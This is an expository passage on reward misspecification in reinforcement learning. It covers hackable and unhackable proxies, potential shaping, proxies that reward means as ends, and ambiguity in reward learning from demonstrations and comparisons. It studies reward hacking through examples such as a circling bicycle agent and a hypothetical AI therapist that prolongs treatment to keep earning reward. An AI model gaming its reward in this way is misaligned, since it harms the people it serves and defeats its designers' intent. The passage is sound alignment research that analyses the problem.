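Suppose the true reward has r = 1. Its two simplifications set r to 2 and to 0. The other neighbouring pair, stay and to-1, cannot tie without changing the rest of the ranking. They tie only if p = 0, which puts to-0 and switch on the same side of stay, while the true reward ranks to-0 below stay and switch above it.

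A small change to r in one direction makes a simplification hackable. A proxy with r = 1.99 is equivalent to the true reward, but one with r = 2.01 reverses the order of stay and to-0. More generally, on any finite policy set where neither the true reward nor the proxy has ties, the proxy must either rank the policies identically or reverse at least one pair. If the true reward has no ties, a proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent must therefore assign exactly the same value to some policies.

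The proxies with r = 2 and r = 0 are also unhackable with each other, although neither simplifies the other. Skalse and colleagues show that any two simplifications of the same reward are unhackable with each other if, as here, neither reverses a strict preference of the original.

### Turning a reward until two policies tie

These proxies are examples of Theorem 2 of Skalse and colleagues, which also gave the cleaning robot an unhackable proxy. The proof gradually changes the original reward R into −R and stops at the first new tie between two policies. There is a first tie because a finite set of policies has finitely many pairs.

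The proof has to get from R to −R without passing through a trivial reward. Shrinking every reward to zero and then making it negative wouldn't work, because the first tie would come at the zero reward, which is trivial and ties all the policies at once. In the two-state MDP, the trivial rewards are those with p = q = 0. They correspond to a single point in the plane of arrows, and turning the arrow avoids that point.

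With only two policies, as for the robot with a single room, a continuous change in the reward function cannot reverse their ranking without making them tie along the way. If the two are stay and switch, their ranking depends only on p + q, which cannot go from positive to negative without passing through zero. Adding policies does not avoid the tie if all the visit counts lie on the same line. For example, a policy that switches with probability ½ at every step has visit counts exactly halfway between those of stay and switch. Its value is therefore always halfway between theirs, so all three policies tie when p + q = 0.

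The 2026 correction in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* excludes policy sets of this kind. The paper describes the correction as minor, since policy sets in practice easily meet the extra condition. The original proof wrongly treats two policies with different visit counts as imposing two conditions on a trivial reward. They impose only one, because a trivial reward just has to give both policies the same value. Three policies whose visit counts are not on a line impose two conditions, which leaves room for a detour around the trivial rewards.

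Even the corrected theorem has no counterpart for faulty world models. The same paper gives an example with two states, two actions and a reward of 1 for choosing the action whose number matches the state. One policy always matches, one matches only in state 0, and one never matches. If the agent can start in either state, the policies rank in that order under every possible transition model. Any unexploitable model must therefore be equivalent.

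### When a reward has a simplification

A simplification must keep every tie in the original reward, so Theorem 2 does not guarantee that one exists. Theorem 3 gives the exact condition for when one does. Each tie restricts how the reward can change, because the arrow representing the reward must stay at right angles to the line joining the tied policies. Ties along parallel lines impose the same restriction, so they count only once. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an obstacle with several equally good ways around it. Policies that lead to different destinations may all have to pass the obstacle, and the choice of route then produces parallel ties across the destinations.

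A non-trivial simplification exists exactly when the number of independent tie directions is at least two less than the dimension of the space that the visit counts span. Two free directions are needed because one only rescales the reward, which leaves the ranking unchanged, and the other lets the reward vector change direction.

Because the kite has two dimensions, a reward with no ties has a simplification, but a reward with one tie does not. For example, when r = 2, keeping stay and to-0 tied requires q = 0, so only p can change. A positive p gives the same ranking, a negative p reverses it, and p = 0 makes the reward trivial.

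The wording of Theorem 3 also needs a correction. Skalse and colleagues define dimension as the number of linearly independent lists of visit counts, which is three here because the plane of the kite does not pass through the origin. With that definition, the theorem wrongly implies that the reward with r = 2 has a further non-trivial simplification. Using the dimension of the plane, which is two, gives the right answer. A corollary of the theorem states that every reward without ties has a non-trivial simplification if there are at least two policies, but this is false when there are exactly two.

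The cleaning robot's eight policies are the corners of a cube, so they span three dimensions and allow more simplification steps. The reward [1, 1.5, 3] has no ties. It simplifies to [1, 1.5, 2.5], where the kitchen ties with the other two rooms together, and that simplifies to [1, 1, 2], where the attic also ties with the bedroom. The process ends there because two independent ties leave only one free direction. The reward [1, 1, 1] has no non-trivial simplification that assigns a value to each room, because any simplification must keep the three rooms equal.

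### Rankings that no reward can produce

Half of the 24 strict rankings in the two-state MDP are impossible because the policies' values are linked. For every reward function,

J(to-0) + J(to-1) = 1.5 · J(stay) + 0.5 · J(switch).

The average value of to-0 and to-1 therefore lies a quarter of the way from stay's value to switch's. This rules out the eight rankings in which stay and switch both rank above the other two policies or both rank below them. It also rules out four more, which would put the average closer to switch's value than to stay's. For example, if the order from worst to best were stay, to-0, switch, to-1, then to-0 would beat stay and to-1 would beat switch, so the average would be more than halfway from stay's value to switch's.

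Abel and colleagues study such limits by treating a task as a set of acceptable policies or as a ranking. Their main example also has two states and two actions, and the task is to choose a different action in each state. Any Markov reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal makes the other two optimal too, because both actions are then optimal in each state, and so any combination of them is optimal. In Skalse and colleagues' MDP, the corresponding task is to accept only the policies stay and switch.

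A reward can express a set of acceptable policies under either of two standards. Under the stricter one, the acceptable policies, and no others, tie for best. Under the looser one, they may differ in value as long as each beats every unacceptable policy. The two-state MDP has 15 non-empty sets of deterministic policies, of which rewards can express nine under the stricter standard and 13 under the looser one. Rewards cannot express {stay, switch} or {to-0, to-1} under either standard. The stricter standard also rules out the four sets of three policies, because any reward that ties three policies also ties the fourth.

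Abel and colleagues' proof explains why those two pairs fail. An agent can get from any suboptimal policy to an optimal one by changing its action in one state at a time, improving at each step. If every acceptable policy beats every unacceptable one, a path that starts at an acceptable policy never leaves the acceptable set, so one-state changes must connect the whole set. Stay and switch differ in both states, so any path of one-state changes between them must pass through to-0 or to-1, which are outside the pair. The same reasoning rules out the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the four acceptable policies all differ in every square.

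These failures also occur outside hand-picked examples. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, they found some sets that no reward could express. The share that rewards could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike, though the researchers caution that such trends may depend on the environments they chose.

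A designer can efficiently check whether any reward expresses a given task. Because value is linear in the reward, each requirement that one policy beat another is a linear inequality in the reward's entries. Linear programming, a standard method for solving such systems, either finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can be expressible in each of two environments even when no single reward expresses it in both.

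### Are these reasonable things to want?

Bowling and colleagues object to defining goals as preferences over policies. They start instead from preferences over histories, the sequences of observations and actions that policies produce. In another of Abel and colleagues' examples, one policy is acceptable and a second, which differs only in a state the agent never reaches, is not. No reward can separate the two, but they produce identical histories, so Bowling and colleagues' assumptions rule out preferring either one. This answers the example fairly well, since a person who cares only about what happens has no reason to prefer either policy.

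The task of using each action in exactly one state is harder to dismiss, because its policies produce different histories. Bowling and colleagues attribute the failure to their fifth condition, which requires that an earlier step not reverse the order of two continuations. In this task, the better action in the second state depends on which action the agent took in the first.

Adding information to the state can remove the obstacle, as it did for targets. In the two-state MDP, suppose the state also records whether the agent moved at the previous step. The reward is 1 if the agent does the same thing again and 0 otherwise, and the first step earns nothing. Stay and switch earn 1 at every later step, so each has a value of 1. In half of all runs, to-0 and to-1 move at the first step and then stay, which loses them 0.5, so each has an average value of 0.75. This reward ranks stay and switch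 above the other two policies, which no reward on the original states can do. The richer state also allows policies that depend on the previous move, so a designer would have to check how the new reward ranks those too.

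## A checkpoint bonus: which changes to a reward keep the ranking

When a task gives a reward only at the end, a learner may act for a long time before it receives one. Designers therefore often add bonuses for progress, a practice called *reward shaping*. These bonuses can speed up learning, but they can also make a bad policy rank first.

Suppose an agent moves from a start to a checkpoint. From there it can go on to a goal, which earns 10 and ends the run, or return to the start. With a discount factor of 0.9, finishing is worth 0.9 · 10 = 9 and circling forever is worth 0. The designer adds a bonus b for each arrival at the checkpoint. An agent that finishes collects the bonus once, for a total of b + 9. An agent that circles collects it every second step, for a total of b(1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + …) = b/0.19. Circling therefore ranks higher once b exceeds about 2.11. With a bonus of 3, finishing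 is worth 12 and circling about 15.8.

Something similar happened in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. It rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

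Ng, Harada and Russell analysed this problem in 1999. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a lecture on their paper, gives a small example without discounting. Each move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and a move in the right direction gives an extra 3. One move forward and one move back then give 2 − 1 = 1 in total, so an agent that goes back and forth for long enough can collect more reward than any agent that reaches the goal.

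### A bonus that the agent has to give back

Ng, Harada and Russell's solution is *potential shaping*. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds

γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

to the reward for each move. The agent gains by entering a state with a high potential and pays when it leaves. In the checkpoint example, let the potential be 3 at the checkpoint and 0 at the start and the goal.

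| | Original reward | Bonus of 3 | Potential of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to checkpoint | 0 | 3 | 2.7 |
| Checkpoint to goal | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Checkpoint to start | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Value of finishing | 9 | 12 | 9 |
| Value of circling | 0 | 15.8 | 0 |

Each loop now earns 2.7 on reaching the checkpoint and loses 3 one step later. Discounting reduces that loss to 2.7, so it exactly cancels the gain.

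The same cancellation happens on any run. Over the first two steps, from s₀ to s₁ to s₂, the added rewards come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] = γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀).

The potential of the state in between cancels. After T steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), and the first term shrinks to zero as T grows. Shaping therefore changes the return of every run by −Φ(s₀), and the value of every policy by the average of −Φ(s₀) over the starting states. The policy doesn't affect the starting state, so all values shift by the same amount. If the start in the example had a potential of 4, finishing would be worth 5 and circling −4. The ranking and the gaps between values stay the same, so a policy nearly optimal before shaping is still nearly optimal afterward.

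The name comes from physics, as Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) explain in *Calculus on MDPs*. The energy needed to move an object against gravity depends only on where it starts and ends. A cyclist who rides a loop in the hills gains no height overall, whatever the route.

The potential has to be 0 wherever a run ends, because the agent never leaves that state and the potential added on arrival is never subtracted. Giving the goal a potential of −12, for instance, would lower the value of finishing to 9 − 0.81 · 12 = −0.72, and circling would rank first. Adding a constant to every reward can change the ranking for the same reason. If the task never ends, adding a constant c is the same as shaping with a potential of −c/(1 − γ) everywhere, so the ranking stays the same. But a positive constant rewards the agent for continuing when the task can end. If every step in the checkpoint example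 earned an extra 2, finishing would be worth 12.8 and circling 20.

Shaping can make learning much easier if the potential is well chosen. Klassen points out that the ideal potential of a state is its value under the best policy, which is 9 at the start and 10 at the checkpoint. The moves that lead to the goal then earn 0 each, and turning back at the checkpoint earns 0.9 · 9 − 10 = −1.9, so an agent can recognize that mistake from the next reward alone. A designer rarely knows these values but may be able to estimate them. In a grid world where each move earned −1 and went in the intended direction about 80% of the time, Ng, Harada and Russell set the potential to minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8.

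They also proved that potential shaping is the only kind of fixed bonus that preserves the best policies for every original reward and all possible transition probabilities. Jenner and colleagues showed that this remains true when the designer knows that certain transitions are impossible. They assume that the discount factor is below 1 and that wherever two different next states are possible, different actions could lead to them.

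### Everything that leaves the ranking unchanged

A designer who works with one known environment has more freedom. Skalse and Abate prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two rewards rank all randomised policies identically exactly when a combination of three operations turns one into the other:

- **Potential shaping**, using the environment's discount factor.
- **Positive scaling**, which multiplies every reward by the same positive number.
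- **Redistribution over next states**, which changes the rewards for the possible results of an action but keeps their average. If a move is equally likely to end in either of two states, rewards of 4 and 0 can become 2 and 2. Rewards for impossible transitions can change freely because no policy ever receives them.

Each operation clearly preserves the ranking, but it is harder to show that no others do. If two rewards rank all policies identically, a policy's value under the first reward must be an affine function of its value under the second, J₁ = a · J₂ + b with a > 0, because values are linear in visit counts. Multiplying the second reward by a, then giving every starting state a potential of −b and every other state a potential of 0, makes the two values equal for every policy.

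We still need to find all the rewards that give every policy the same value. After averaging over next states, a reward has one number for each state and action, which makes four for the factory machine from the first section. The visit counts of the machine's policies impose three independent conditions on these four numbers, which leaves one degree of freedom. Potential shaping also has one degree of freedom, because the potential of the good state has to be 0, since the machine starts there, but the potential of the worn state can be anything. In general, both numbers of degrees of freedom equal the number of states minus one, so shaping accounts for all the remaining freedom.

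For example, a potential of 2 for the worn state turns the item reward into a rather odd-looking one:

| | Item reward | Shaped item reward |
|---|---|---|
| Run a good machine | 3 | 4 |
| Run a worn machine | 2 | 1 |
| Repair a good machine | 0 | 0 |
| Repair a worn machine | 0 | −2 |

Run-only is still worth 4 + 1 = 5, and run-and-repair is still worth 4 · 4/3 − 2 · 2/3 = 4. The half-price reward reverses the order of some randomised policies, even though it looks much closer to the item reward.

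The theorem holds for one environment at a time, because redistribution depends on the transition probabilities and shaping depends on the discount factor. If the designer of the checkpoint task forgets the discount factor and pays Φ(next state) − Φ(current state), each visit to the checkpoint earns Φ on arrival and loses Φ one step later, which is worth only 0.9Φ after discounting. The net bonus is 0.1Φ per visit, and circling ranks first once Φ exceeds about 21.1. Skalse and Abate show that shaping with the wrong discount factor can change the best policies in every environment where actions affect what happens next. They find this surprising because people often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily.

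### Keeping only the best policies

Many more changes are possible if only the best policies have to stay the same. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) characterises all of them. The designer picks any new value ψ(s) for each state. The new reward for an action plus the discounted ψ of the next state must then equal ψ(s) on average if the action was optimal before, and be lower by any amount if it wasn't.

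With the sound-item reward, the best policy for the factory machine is run-and-repair, which is worth 4 from the good state and 2 from the worn one. If we use these values as ψ and change only r, the reward for running a worn machine, the condition is r + ½ · 2 < 2, or r < 1, because running leaves the machine worn. The sound-item reward (r = 0) and the spoilage reward (r = −4) both satisfy it, as would r = −1,000. With the half-price reward, r = 1 and run-only ties with run-and-repair.

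If the other three rewards stay fixed, however, each value of r gives a different ranking of the randomised policies, because the three operations cannot change r without changing one of the others. A designer who relies on the wider class is depending on training to reach the best policy, since the order of the policies below it may have changed.

### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

The checkpoint is useful only because it leads to the goal. Its value is high, but the original reward for reaching it is 0. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study proxies that conflate value and reward by rewarding a state for the future reward it makes possible. They give an example where even slight conflation makes the worst policy rank best, although the proxy encourages the agent to pass through useful states.

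The example has three states and no discounting, and policies are ranked by their average reward per step. The *common* state earns 0, the *instrumental* state earns −1, and the *terminal* state, which is an end in itself but doesn't end the run, earns a large reward M. At each step in the common state, an agent that tries to leave has a small probability ε of reaching the instrumental state. There it can stay or move to the terminal state, which sends it back to the common state. The best policy always tries to move to the next state, while the worst stays in the instrumental state forever and averages −1.

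With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves on spends about 98% of its time waiting in the common state and averages a reward of 0.97 per step. The proxy changes the reward at the instrumental state from −1 to M/20, or 5.

| Policy | True average | Proxy average |
|---|---|---|
| Always move on | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Stay at the instrumental state | −1 | 5 |

The proxy reward is still 20 times as large at the terminal state as at the instrumental one. But the agent can collect 5 at every step, whereas it must wait about 100 steps for each 100. The formulas in the longer version that Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) posted earlier imply that a proxy reward of M/20 at the instrumental state causes this reversal whenever ε is below 1/19, whatever the value of M. With ε = 0.01 and M = 100, any proxy reward above about 0.99 there causes it.

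Their main theorem concerns proxies of the form (1 − β) · reward + β · value, where β measures the degree of confusion. For any fixed β above 0, the best policy under the proxy is the worst one under the true reward if M is large enough and ε is small enough. With the numbers used here, a β of about 2% is enough, because the instrumental state is nearly as valuable as the terminal one (about 97 versus 99, relative to the common state).

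Adding the same values as a potential would do no harm. An agent that stays at the instrumental state would gain 97 once, on arrival, and then 97 − 97 = 0 at each further step, so its long-run average would still be −1. Adding a difference of values rewards the agent only for moving to a better state, not for every step it spends in a valuable one. Marklund and colleagues draw a similar contrast with work by Knox and colleagues (2024), who used the *optimal advantage* as a reward. This is the value of taking an action and then acting optimally, minus the value of the current state, so it is what remains after shaping with the ideal potential. Using it as the reward preserves the best policies, but Knox and colleagues found that agents did badly in several environments when a learned reward only approximated it.

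The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect their definition of the mix-up to be too narrow for real cases. They suggest that the danger arises where states with high reward are hard to revisit and valuable states with low reward are easy to revisit. A goal that ends the run is an extreme case, since the agent can reach it only once. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent trained on a reward learned from people's judgments had to climb a ladder to get a key, but it stayed on the top rung. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist that earns reward whenever a patient resists a compulsion for a minute. The therapist could repeat this exercise indefinitely and never cure the patient, because a cured patient would leave and earn it no more reward.

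### A card game scored in two ways

In chess, the end is easy to separate from the means. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) assigns a reward of 1 to a win, −1 to a loss and 0 to every other position, so protecting the queen counts only if it helps to win. *CoupVisor* (Huynh, 2026) tried to move from rewarding means to rewarding ends in Coup, a card game in which players bluff about their hidden cards and spend coins to eliminate one another.

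Huynh compared two ways of learning from logs of simulated games between scripted players. *Behaviour cloning* learns to predict the logged player's move and uses no reward. The other method was DQN, which was also used in the Atari experiments, and Huynh tried it with two rewards. The first added up changes in coins, a term for eliminations and a bonus for choosing the same move as the logged player. The second was 1 for choosing the logged move if the player who made it went on to win, and 0 otherwise.

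| Policy | First reward, per game | Second reward, per game |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 1.04 | 3.38 |
| DQN | −0.29 | 6.74 |
| Random | −0.60 | 1.32 |

Under the second reward, DQN also beat four hand-written strategies, the best of which scored 3.68. Huynh concludes that the choice of reward, not the algorithm, decided which policy won.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Random play came last both times, although Huynh writes that the order inverts completely. The swap at the top is also not a reversal in the formal sense, because Huynh retrained DQN on the second reward, which produced a different policy. The retraining ran for 1,000 episodes instead of 100, so some of the improvement may come from longer training. The reported scores for this run are also hard to reconcile. At 1,000 episodes, the learning curve shows an average of about 5.9 per episode, while the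 training summary lists 17.8.

Neither reward measures how well a policy plays, because the tests replay logged games and a policy's choice has no effect on what happens next. Under the first reward, all three policies' scores per step fit 0.4 × (share of moves that match the log) − 0.094. The ranking therefore depended entirely on imitation, at which behaviour cloning should excel. It matched 40% of the logged moves, against 19% for DQN and 14% for random play.

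The second reward also measures imitation, but only of winners. That is probably closer to good play, though winners also make bad moves and lucky ones. The rules require players with at least ten coins to spend seven on a coup, which eliminates one of an opponent's cards, but Huynh found that DQN chose another move in 151 of 181 such situations. The benchmark does not include the share of games each policy would win, which the second reward was meant to approximate.

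## A safe and a risky option: when data leave the reward ambiguous

In most of the cases so far, someone wrote the reward function. In *reward learning*, a program infers one from data about what people want, such as demonstrations of a task or judgments about which of two results is better. The basic difficulty is that several reward functions may fit the same data, however much there is. If they rank policies differently, the data do not determine what the program should do.

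Suppose a kitchen robot can cook a decent meal every time, or try an ambitious recipe that is equally likely to turn out bad or excellent. It has to learn how much its owner values each result. Here are two possibilities:

| | Bad | Decent | Excellent | Safe recipe | Risky recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep reward | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Flat reward | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.75 |

The owner tastes the meals in pairs and always names the better one. Both rewards rank excellent above decent and decent above bad, so the owner's answers are the same under either, and the robot could not learn which reward is right from any number of further tastings. Yet the risky recipe is better under the steep reward and worse under the flat one, as it is whenever its chance of producing an excellent meal is between one third and two thirds.

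### Why mistakes can help

Now suppose the owner sometimes names the worse meal, and does so more often when the two are close in value. A common model of such mistakes is *Boltzmann noise*, in which the probability of choosing x over y is

1 / (1 + exp(−β · (R(x) − R(y)))).

The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. With β = 1, the two rewards predict different answers:

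| Choice | Steep reward | Flat reward |
|---|---|---|
| Decent over bad | 73% | 73% |
| Excellent over decent | 88% | 62% |
| Excellent over bad | 95% | 82% |

The robot can calculate differences in value from these percentages. If the owner picks the excellent meal over the decent one 88% of the time, the log odds are ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2, which is the difference in value between the two meals under the steep reward.

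In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse and colleagues conclude, oddly, that noisy comparisons can be more informative than error-free ones, but they warn that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. For example, an owner who made a mistake 10% of the time on every pair would pick the better meal 90% of the time in all three rows under either reward, so the robot couldn't use these percentages to tell the rewards apart. The robot also has to ask the same question many times to estimate the percentages.

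### Ambiguity and tolerance

Skalse and colleagues describe a data source as a function f that maps each reward function to the unlimited data the source would produce under that reward. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of data from the source can distinguish the two rewards. Grouping reward functions that produce the same data divides the set of reward functions into non-overlapping groups, called a partition. This partition is the *ambiguity* of the data source.

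An application of the learned reward, such as finding the best policy, is also a function of the reward, g. Its *ambiguity tolerance* is the partition that groups together rewards with the same result under g. The data are sufficient for the application if f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂), which means that rewards in the same group under f are also in the same group under g.

Error-free tastings of three meals divide the rewards into 13 groups, one for each possible order of the meals, including ties. If the robot can produce any of the three meals for certain and only needs to know which are best, it only has to distinguish seven groups, one for each set of meals that could be best. The tastings are sufficient for this because the order of the meals determines which are best. They are not sufficient for choosing between the safe and risky recipes, because the steep and flat rewards put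 the meals in the same order but lead to different choices.

Processing the data cannot reduce its ambiguity about the reward, but it can increase it. If a researcher asks each question many times and keeps only the majority answer, this removes both the Boltzmann noise and the information about the size of the differences in reward. The processed data can then no longer distinguish the steep reward from the flat one, although the original data could.

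### What unlimited data can settle

Skalse and colleagues worked out how ambiguous several data sources leave the reward, assuming that the learner correctly models how people produce the data. In the table below, a *run* is a complete sequence from a starting state, and a *fragment* is any finite piece of a run. Shaping and redistribution are the reward changes described in the checkpoint section, which preserve the ranking of policies.

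| Data | What remains open | What the data fix in the same environment |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal demonstrations | Any change that keeps the same optimal actions | Best policies only |
| Boltzmann-rational demonstrations | Shaping and redistribution | Whole ranking |
| Boltzmann comparisons of fragments | Nothing that matters | Whole ranking |
| Boltzmann comparisons of runs | Shaping with equal potentials at all starting states | Whole ranking |
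| Error-free comparisons of fragments or runs | Depends on the environment | Neither, in general |
| Choices between lotteries over runs | The same shaping, and positive scaling | Whole ranking |

Most of these sources also leave open the rewards for steps that the agent can never take.

The result for optimal demonstrations requires the demonstrator to take every optimal action at least some of the time. Otherwise, an action the demonstrator avoids might be just as good as the ones taken, and a reward of zero everywhere would explain any behaviour.

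A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(β · Q), where Q is the value of taking that action and acting optimally afterwards. The worse an action is, the less often the demonstrator chooses it, so an observer can infer the differences in value from the frequencies. Skalse and colleagues found the same ambiguity for another popular model, maximum causal entropy, in which the demonstrator balances earning reward against keeping its actions random.

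Boltzmann comparisons of fragments determine even the zero point of the reward. A person can compare a single step with an empty fragment, which has a return of 0, and the odds then give the reward for that step. When people compare only complete runs, there is no empty fragment to compare against, so the returns are known only up to a constant.

Error-free comparisons of sequences can sometimes reveal the sizes of differences too. Suppose the owner compares two days of meals, with a discount factor of 0.9. Two decent meals are worth 2 + 0.9 · 2 = 3.8 under both rewards. A bad meal followed by an excellent one is worth 4.6 under the steep reward and 3.25 under the flat one, so a single error-free answer distinguishes the two rewards.

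Skalse and colleagues give an example with one state and two actions, whose rewards are 1 and 1 + γ. Taking the better action once is as good as taking the other twice in a row, and only rewards with the same ratio preserve this tie. Error-free comparisons of fragments therefore determine the rewards except for their scale. In other environments, the comparisons stay the same under any change that keeps the order of the rewards and keeps zero at zero, and such changes can alter even which policy is best. Skalse and colleagues did not determine exactly how much ambiguity remains when complete runs are compared.

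Asking the owner to choose between lotteries addresses the problem most directly. The robot could ask whether the owner prefers a decent meal for certain or an even chance of a bad or an excellent one. If it then changes the odds, each well-chosen question halves the range of possible values for the decent meal. Ten error-free answers narrow this range to about 0.1% of the gap between the values of the bad and excellent meals. This assumes that the owner chooses by expected value, as in the standard theory of lotteries.

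### The same best policy with a different ranking below it

Suppose the robot has three recipes that reliably produce a bad, a decent and an excellent meal, and it watches an owner who always cooks the excellent one. The rewards (1, 2, 4), (2, 1, 4) and (0, 0, 1) all fit this behaviour perfectly, although they rank the bad meal below, above and equal to the decent one, respectively. An optimal demonstrator never chooses an inferior meal, so the robot can't learn from the demonstrations which of the other two is worse.

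A Boltzmann-rational owner with the steep reward and β = 1 would cook the bad meal about 4% of the time, the decent one 11% and the excellent one 84%. With the reward (2, 1, 4), the owner would cook the bad meal about 11% of the time and the decent one 4%. Skalse and Abate show that optimal demonstrations do not determine the policy ranking in any environment except those with a single state and two actions. Particular rewards can be exceptions, such as when every action is optimal and so all policies tie.

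An older approach measures ambiguity by how many rewards remain possible. In *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and limit the size of the weights. Learning that one policy is at least as good as another rules out all the weights on one side of a flat surface. The ambiguity is the volume of the remaining weights. Brown and colleagues prove that knowing the full ranking of policies never leaves more ambiguity than knowing only the best policy.

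They also calculate that each random comparison halves the volume, so seven comparisons would rule out about 99% of it. This assumes that all the possible comparisons together would rule out nearly everything. Three meals with a separate weight for each have six strict orders, which take up equal volumes, so tastings of single meals can never reduce the volume below a sixth. That sixth contains suitably scaled copies of both the steep and flat rewards. Volume also doesn't show whether the remaining rewards disagree about anything important. Rewards that differ only in scale take up volume without changing any ranking, and a small volume may still contain rewards that reverse a ranking.

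Random comparisons based on the true reward are not available in practice, so Brown and colleagues generated rankings automatically. They trained a policy to imitate the demonstrator, added increasing amounts of randomness to its actions, and assumed that more randomness meant worse behaviour. Policies trained on rewards learned from these rankings could significantly outperform the demonstrator in simulated robot tasks and Atari games.

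### When the environment changes

A learned reward that ranks policies perfectly in training may rank them wrongly in a slightly different environment. Suppose the robot learns from the owner's choice of recipes that the risky one is worth 0.5 more than the safe one. If the safe recipe has a reward of 2, the risky one must average 2.5. Rewards of 1 for a bad meal and 4 for an excellent one average 2.5, but so do rewards of 104 for a bad meal and −99 for an excellent one.

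These two rewards are equivalent as long as the odds are even. If a better oven raises the chance of an excellent meal to 51%, the true value of the risky recipe rises to 0.49 · 1 + 0.51 · 4 = 2.53. Under the strange reward, its value falls to 0.49 · 104 − 0.51 · 99 = 0.47, so the robot switches to the safe recipe even though the risky one has improved.

Skalse and colleagues prove this in general (Theorem 4.2). Their result applies if the data cannot distinguish reward functions that differ only by redistribution, and transition probabilities change for some state-action pairs in the new environment. For any average rewards we choose for those pairs in the new environment, some reward function has those averages and still fits the training data perfectly. This holds however small the change in probabilities is.

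Skalse and Abate illustrate this with an agent on a slippery grid. When it tries to move right, it is equally likely to go straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. The other directions work the same way. One reward function could give 1 for any of these rightward moves and −1 for leftward moves. Another could give −1 for going straight right and 2 for going diagonally right, with the signs reversed for leftward moves. Trying to go right gives an average reward of 1 under both. If the floor stops being slippery, going right is better under the first reward function and going left is better under the second.

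Both optimal and Boltzmann-rational demonstrations have this weakness because they depend only on the average reward of each action. Noisy comparisons of runs avoid it because the person judges the results directly. These comparisons cannot distinguish rewards that differ only by shaping, but such rewards rank policies the same way whatever the transition probabilities are. However, the comparisons contain no information about results that could not occur in training.

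Changing the discount factor causes problems for any data source that doesn't determine the shaping, because the shaping rewards then no longer cancel out, as in the checkpoint example. If the learned reward includes a potential of 1,000 at an intermediate state and the discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.89, the agent gains an extra 10 each time it visits that state, which may outweigh all the other rewards. Changing only the starting states does no harm if the agent could reach every state in training.

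Assuming that the reward depends only on the state and action avoids the problem in Theorem 4.2, because it makes redistribution impossible. But this only helps if the assumption is true, and for the kitchen robot it would fix the risky recipe's reward at 2.5 whatever the odds of success. Collecting data in several environments works better. If the risky recipe is worth 2.5 at even odds and 2.8 when the chance of an excellent meal is 60%, the reward must be 4 for an excellent meal and 1 otherwise.

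The theorem describes which rewards the data allow, but a learning algorithm might not choose such a perverse one. An algorithm that favoured small numbers would be unlikely to choose 104 and −99. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards can remove some of these problems, but the true reward must then also satisfy the restriction.

### When people do not choose as the model assumes

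If the learner has the wrong model of human choice, it infers a reward that would have produced the same data under that model. For example, the owner might pick the excellent meal 88% of the time because the difference is easy to taste, even though the difference in reward is only 0.5. A robot that assumes Boltzmann noise with β = 1 would infer a difference of 2 and choose the risky recipe by mistake.

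Skalse and Abate (2022) asked which errors in the model are harmless. A learner that assumes demonstrations are Boltzmann-rational is guaranteed to recover the correct policy ranking only if its error is in β. If the true β is 2 and the learner assumes 1, it infers that every difference in value is twice as large as it really is, but the ranking stays the same.

The demonstrator can deviate much more from the model if only the best policy matters. They then only have to take every action sometimes and the optimal ones most often. If an owner cooks the excellent meal 60% of the time, the bad one 30% and the decent one 10%, the robot would correctly identify the best meal but rank the bad one above the decent one.

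The optimality model assumes that the owner never makes mistakes. If the owner occasionally cooks a bad meal by accident, a learner using this model has to conclude that bad meals are as good as excellent ones.

Even if the assumed discount factor and transition probabilities are nearly right, the learned ranking is not guaranteed to be nearly right, though Skalse and Abate wrote in 2022 that it presumably would be. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, for identical rankings, to 1, for opposite rankings. For all the standard models of demonstrations, a distance below 0.5 cannot be guaranteed, however small the error in either setting.

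Small errors in the observed behaviour can be even worse. If two meals differ in value by 0.01, a Boltzmann-rational owner with β = 1 picks the better one 50.25% of the time. If the values were reversed, the owner would pick that same meal 49.75% of the time. The robot would need about 160,000 answers before 50.25% was two standard errors away from 50%, and with fewer it could easily learn the opposite ranking. Skalse and Abate prove that every model in which behaviour changes gradually with the reward has this problem. But their distance between reward functions ignores scale, so a reversal between two nearly equal meals counts as a complete failure. The owner would hardly notice getting the worse meal, unless β is low and the meals differ by more than the choices suggest.

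Learning the choice model along with the reward does not easily resolve the ambiguity. Skalse and Abate cite Armstrong and Mindermann's (2018) result that a learner favouring simple explanations can always find degenerate ones when it infers both from the same behaviour. Skalse and Abate recommend examining learned rewards carefully and combining demonstrations with other kinds of data.

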